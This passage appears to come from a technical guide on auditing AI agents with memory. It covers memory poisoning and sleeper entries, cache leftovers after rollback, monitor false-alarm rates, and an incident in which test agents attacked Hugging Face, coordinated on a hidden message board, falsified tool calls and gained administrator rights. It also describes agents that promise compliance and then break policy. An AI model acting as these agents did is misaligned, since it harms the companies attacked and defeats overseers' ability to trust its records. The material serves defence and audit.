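Suppose an engineer tells the shop's agent to correct a price directly in the production database. If the agent does this, it follows her instruction but violates entry A. To judge the action, the auditor needs to know whether the operator lets engineers make exceptions, and if so, for which changes and for how long.

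When instructions conflict, the auditor should first compare the authority of the people behind them. Recency can then decide between two instructions from the same person. If the newest instruction always took precedence, a note the agent wrote yesterday would override a rule the operator set last year. If the engineer may approve single corrections, the exception covers only this price.

Sometimes a user changes only part of a request. A customer might ask for a refund and a receipt by email, then decide to keep the product but still want the receipt. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which the harness tracked which permission depended on which part of the instructions, so it could withdraw only the affected permissions. Both safety and task success improved with three models on two tasks.

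ContextCov's strict reading of ambiguous rules makes sense before an action, when a developer can still add an exception. After the action, the same strictness could lead an auditor to label a legitimate correction as a violation. If the auditor can't establish which instruction had priority, it is better to judge the action under each reading. If the verdicts differ, the auditor should leave the case open and report which decision is missing.

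### Agents that state a rule and then break it

Asking an agent whether it will follow a rule is a poor test of whether it does. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, use the term *say-do gap* for the difference between what an agent says it will do and what it does. They measured it with three open-weight models in 5,760 runs, using workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields.

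In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and another model rated its commitment from 1 to 5. The agent then chose one of several courses of action, received a challenge to its choice, and had to decide again. A run counted as a say-do gap if the commitment scored at least 4 and the final choice broke the policy.

All three models promised to comply, with ratings at the top of the scale, but their compliance under pressure differed. An auditor who relied on the promises would have concluded that replacing one model with another changed nothing. The models' decisions showed significant changes for some pairs of models but not for others.

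The researchers gave three models the same memory, which described an assistant for whom rules were non-negotiable and recorded three occasions on which it had refused to cut corners. They also ran each model without this memory, and found that the memory greatly improved compliance in one model and made almost no difference in the other two. A company that changes its model can therefore get different behaviour even when a diff of the memory store shows no change.

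The decisions were choices from a list, so the results may not carry over exactly to agents that use tools, but the method does. Kang and colleagues run the original model twice with the same memory to measure how much its behaviour varies by chance, and count a change of model as significant only if behaviour differs by more than that. Suppose the shop's old model refuses 46 of 50 unapproved refunds in one test run and 48 in another, and a new model with the same memory entries refuses 30. The operator should then treat the new model as a change in how the agent handles money, even if it repeats the refund policy perfectly when asked.

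## What production systems hide from an audit

The operator of a live agent rarely has all the evidence a full audit needs. In the online shop, the log may contain every tool call but none of the memory entries that the harness put in the prompt. Part of the agent's state may be on the model provider's servers, and records that existed in March may have expired by July. If the shop does keep good records, there may be too many to read.

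### Retrievals that leave no line in the log

An agent's model can retrieve a memory by calling a search tool, which leaves a tool call in the log. The harness can also search the memory store itself and add the results to the prompt, which leaves no trace in the log of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, uses the term *retrieval observability* for whether access to memory produces a logged tool call.

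Leong studied attacks in which a planted memory leads the agent to send data to an attacker. If the agent can learn the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, the log has to show a retrieval before the message. The log showed this sequence in all 289 successful attacks that met this condition, across 87 scenario configurations and four models. The sequence disappeared when the harness delivered the planted text. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 80 successful attacks with tool-based retrieval and in none of the 141 where the harness delivered the text.

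The zero is partly due to the design, because Leong kept the planted text out of the store the agent could search. The result shows that this kind of log can miss an attack, but not how often it misses real ones.

A log of tool calls can also mislead an auditor. In another test, Leong always put the planted value in the prompt and varied only whether the memory store contained it too. The agent searched its memory in every session. It retrieved the value in all 108 trials when the store held it, and in none of the 108 when the store didn't. In the second group, an auditor reading the log would see a memory search that returned nothing harmful, although the planted value was already in the prompt.

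An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the pattern as a first filter for attacks. The current version withdraws that advice because agents also look up an address and then send an email during legitimate work. The detector flagged between 24.7 and 57.6 percent of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85 percent of its alerts would be correct. Checking only the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and combining the two checks still flagged 45 percent.

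The best remedy for the missing data is to log each of the harness's retrievals as a separate event, which OpenTelemetry's format already allows. The shop could then show that entry B, "Refunds up to $500 are pre-approved", was in the prompt when the agent paid the $400. Rerunning the search on an old copy of the memory store is less reliable, because the search index or settings may have changed.

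### Entries that do nothing until later

Entry B has no effect on a day when nobody asks for a refund. An auditor watching the agent that day will see nothing wrong, but the entry will still be there when the next complaint arrives. *Hidden in Memory* calls deliberate attacks of this kind *sleeper memory poisoning*.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted instructions across sessions. They joined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions and ran them with five memory systems. The attacker acted only once, usually by planting the instruction in a tool result in the first task session. The researchers checked whether the system stored the instruction, later searches returned it, and the agent acted on it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences of similar tasks.

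| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the instruction | Later tasks in which a search returned it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs in which the agent acted on it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

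An auditor who examined a single later task would usually find nothing. With Graphiti, the agent acted on the instruction at least once in a quarter of the runs, but in one of every 13 later tasks. The gap was wider when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. With Memora, the agent then acted on the instruction in 5.3 percent of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2 percent of runs.

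Watching only the session in which the agent first reads the instruction can be just as misleading. Yang and colleagues had a model refine the instruction for each memory system. With the refined versions, agents using Graphiti obeyed immediately in 4.3 percent of runs and later in 30.1 percent. For Mem0, the figures were 9.7 and 39.8 percent.

In sequences that mixed different kinds of task, the effect weakened for four of the systems after the first ten sessions, but with Letta it stayed at about 15 percent of tasks beyond the thirtieth. But when the memory was full of earlier conversations, agents using Letta never acted on the instruction, although the system had stored it in 96 percent of runs. A test on a nearly empty memory is therefore weak evidence about one that has been in use for a year.

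A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. In an article on the technology site Stuff, the Regina researcher reports that attacks using slow drift or a hidden trigger could pass evaluations that checked one step at a time. Some agents' behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect, so a return to normal behaviour does not prove that the danger has passed. The article supports testing over several sessions, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how many attacks such tests would catch.

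The number of clean sessions an auditor would need is easy to underestimate. If an entry affects a fraction $p$ of sessions, the chance that $n$ independent sessions all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If a memory entry matters in 1 percent of sessions, an audit of 30 sessions has a 74 percent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes 299 sessions, and the calculation assumes that next month's requests will resemble this month's.

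Starting from the entries is quicker. For each entry that could authorize an action, the auditor can write a request that should trigger it and run that request on a copy of the system. A request for a $400 refund would test entry B. The method works only for triggers the auditor can guess. Since Gao and colleagues found that harmless-looking records can become harmful in combination, the auditor should repeat the tests as the store changes. Whatever an earlier audit found, the harness should still check for a genuine approval at the moment of payment.

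### State left on the model's server after a rollback

When a model reads a prompt, the server computes intermediate values for each token. It can keep these values in a *key/value cache* to avoid processing the same text again at the next step. When an application deletes part of a conversation, the values for that part may remain in the cache.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether such leftovers affect what an agent does. In their scenario, an agent has to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. It reads a text that names someone else, and the application rejects that line of work and removes it from the transcript. Zhang and Yang then ran the final step with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the corrected transcript, giving the model identical text both times. They tested 63 cases, combining seven open-weight models, three sources for the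 rejected text and three degrees of forcefulness.

The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache, and in none with the rebuilt cache. The wrong recipient's name never appeared in the final request, so a log of requests would not have revealed the cause. To rule out an effect of the cache's length, the researchers replaced the name in the rejected text with the same number of neutral tokens, and all 25 errors disappeared.

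The share of 25 in 63 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Two models, Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B, failed in all nine of their cases, while three others never failed. The models were also fairly small, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. But even when the rejected text only stated a recipient and contained no command, the agent used that recipient in 7 of 21 cases.

The usual precautions didn't prevent the errors. The rollback function in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, restored the transcript correctly but had no control over the cache, and the agent still failed in 25 of 45 cases with five of the models. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures in a matching test from 25 to 14. Rebuilding the session's cache, cutting it back to the last approved point or restoring a saved copy prevented every failure.

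The fault can occur only when an application continues a session with its old cache. Some servers, such as vLLM, avoid it by reusing cached values only for text that is present in the new request. Zhang and Yang list the caches inside commercial services as "unknown". A company that rents a model can't inspect them, but it can start a new session after a rollback and send the full corrected transcript. Shah and Kathrotia propose adding a flag to the rollback record when the server doesn't expose its cache, so that an auditor can see where the evidence ends.

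Retained cache state also makes replay weaker evidence. An auditor who replays an event from the saved transcript normally builds a fresh cache. The agent may then choose the right recipient every time, and the auditor may wrongly attribute the original error to chance.

### Stores that nobody declared

Agents can also keep notes in places that nobody has listed as memory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

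Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in the cache of an internal software repository. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

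An audit that compared each agent's own memory before and after a session would have missed the board, even though the board worked as shared memory. Agents that started later read the notes of earlier ones and continued their work. In one case, an agent took over a project from another that had the same task.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had unusually good access, but it had limits.

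| Evidence | What the investigators could review | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1.2 million entries from the main board, many of them fragments of files | Messages on other boards and outside services |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the models' written reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Times | Approximate start and end of each run | Recorded times for individual actions, which they had to reconstruct |
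| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents | The research model behind the other 95 percent, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| OpenAI's systems | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | Direct access |

The choice of transcripts affected the findings. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. An auditor who receives only the runs that look suspicious can't learn how the other runs contributed.

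To check the larger set's coverage, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors can use the same method, because a stored entry with no matching write in any trace shows that some traces are missing.

The records may also have been altered. METR estimates that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no successful deletion from the board but couldn't rule one out. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it.

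The investigation did not cover other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went. Fortune reports that the review covered 7 to 13 July. METR says the review period formally began on 26 June, but that almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

Before an agent goes into service, a company can look for undeclared stores by listing every place where one session can write and another can read, including caches, shared folders, comments and file names. It can then leave a harmless marker in each place from one session and try to find it from another. If the second session finds the marker, the company should block that route or include it in the audit.

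### A thousand alerts for nine mismatches

Suppose the shop's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 conflicts with what the operator authorized. An automatic check finds 90 percent of these mismatches and wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper actions. Each day it flags 9 of the 10 mismatches and about 1,000 proper actions, so fewer than 1 percent of the alerts the auditor receives are real.

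With $\pi$ for the share of actions that are mismatches, $r$ for the share of those that the check finds and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}.$$

| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

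At five minutes each, 1,009 alerts would take 84 hours to review. Finding all ten mismatches instead of nine would barely change the workload, so reducing false alarms matters more. But a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01 percent is hard to demonstrate. The shop would need about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that its rate is that low.

The shop can raise the share of alerts that are real by checking fewer actions. Suppose 2,000 of the daily actions are payments or writes to production, and these include eight of the ten mismatches. The same check would then produce about 27 alerts, 7 of them real. It would miss the two mismatches among the other actions, but the shop could check a random sample of those.

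Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also conclude that a monitor should rank runs for people to review. They tested ways of detecting when customer-service agents fail without an error message. Their best single method, comparing the model's internal activations with those from successful runs, scored 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the text of the runs scored 0.551. They also asked another model, Mistral-24B, whether each run had succeeded, but this was no help because it called 99 percent of them failures. Companies that rent a model usually can't read its activations, so they have to rely on the weaker methods.

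Replaying every alert would be impractical. Thirty-six replays of each version of an event are enough to detect a rise in the refund rate from 50 to 80 percent. An alert with four retrieved entries therefore takes 180 replays, 36 for each entry and 36 for the unedited event. For 1,009 alerts, that is 181,620 replays a day, almost twice the number of actions the agents originally took.

Ordinary code can close many alerts by finding a valid approval. For the rest, the auditor could first run four replays with all memories and four with none. An alert would need the longer test only if the results differed or the action was serious.

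Reading the traces is also expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though part of the total went on analysing the message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

Those agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Still, METR thinks the work would have been impossible in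 the time available without AI.

### Finding the fault in a long trace

Once an alert proves real, the auditor has to find where the error began. Early methods did this badly on two benchmarks, Who&When and TRAIL. TRAIL contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Shah and Kathrotia note that long-context models were poor at locating these errors.

Results on Who&When have improved, but its traces average only 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The original error typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, a travel-planning agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

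The researchers ran five existing methods on both benchmarks with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in 30.4 to 36.4 percent of the Who&When traces but in only 2.8 to 13.2 percent of the other benchmark's longer traces. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

A new method from the same researchers reached 24.1 percent, and came within five steps of the error in 37.4 percent of cases. It summarizes the trace in segments, then retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and compares it with earlier instructions. This helps it distinguish a step that introduced an error from one that correctly followed a faulty instruction. A stronger model might do better, but the human labels are also uncertain. When two people independently annotated the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and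 their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time.

A high score for locating faults can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on the data they examined. In many of the failures the agent gave up, and the labels placed the fault at that point by convention. The researchers also used replay to look for a step after which the task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, naming the last step was little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best such rule. An auditor should ask for that figure before buying a tool that claims to locate faults.

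These single-run benchmarks don't test for errors that memory carries over from earlier runs. The error behind entry C, the outdated database address, began when the agent wrote the note in March, so even a perfect search of the July trace would find only the moment when the harness retrieved the note.

### When the evidence expires or has to go

An entry can outlast the records that explain it. Claude Managed Agents guaranteed older memory versions for 30 days, which would not have covered the four months between the engineer's message and the write to production. The shop would have needed to export the history or keep the source message for as long as entry C existed.

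Repairs after an incident can also destroy evidence. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced the software repository that agents had been misusing. The change erased an earlier message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. A team that has to clear a compromised store should first save a copy where the agents can't reach it.

In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs for high-risk systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

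| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
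| GDPR, Article 17 | Whoever decides why and how to process the personal data | Erase the data without undue delay when a listed ground applies and no exception does |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

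An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers qualify for credit probably would. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, and doesn't specifically mention memory writes or retrievals. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the organisation's control, which would normally exclude a cache on the model provider's server.

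The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. But the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The shop therefore can't assume that the logging duty justifies keeping everything in a log, and has to decide which personal data the log needs.

Suppose the customer who received the $400 asks the shop to erase her data. The shop might delete her name and the text of her complaint while keeping the amount, the time, the identifier of entry B and the empty approval field. Those fields can still show that the agent paid without authority, even if they no longer identify her. Replacing her name with a code would not by itself make the record anonymous, because the GDPR still treats data as personal if the shop can link the code back to her.

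But without her complaint, the auditor can no longer replay the original request to find out whether entry B caused the refund. If the payment is already in dispute, the exception for legal claims may allow the shop to keep the complaint until the dispute ends.
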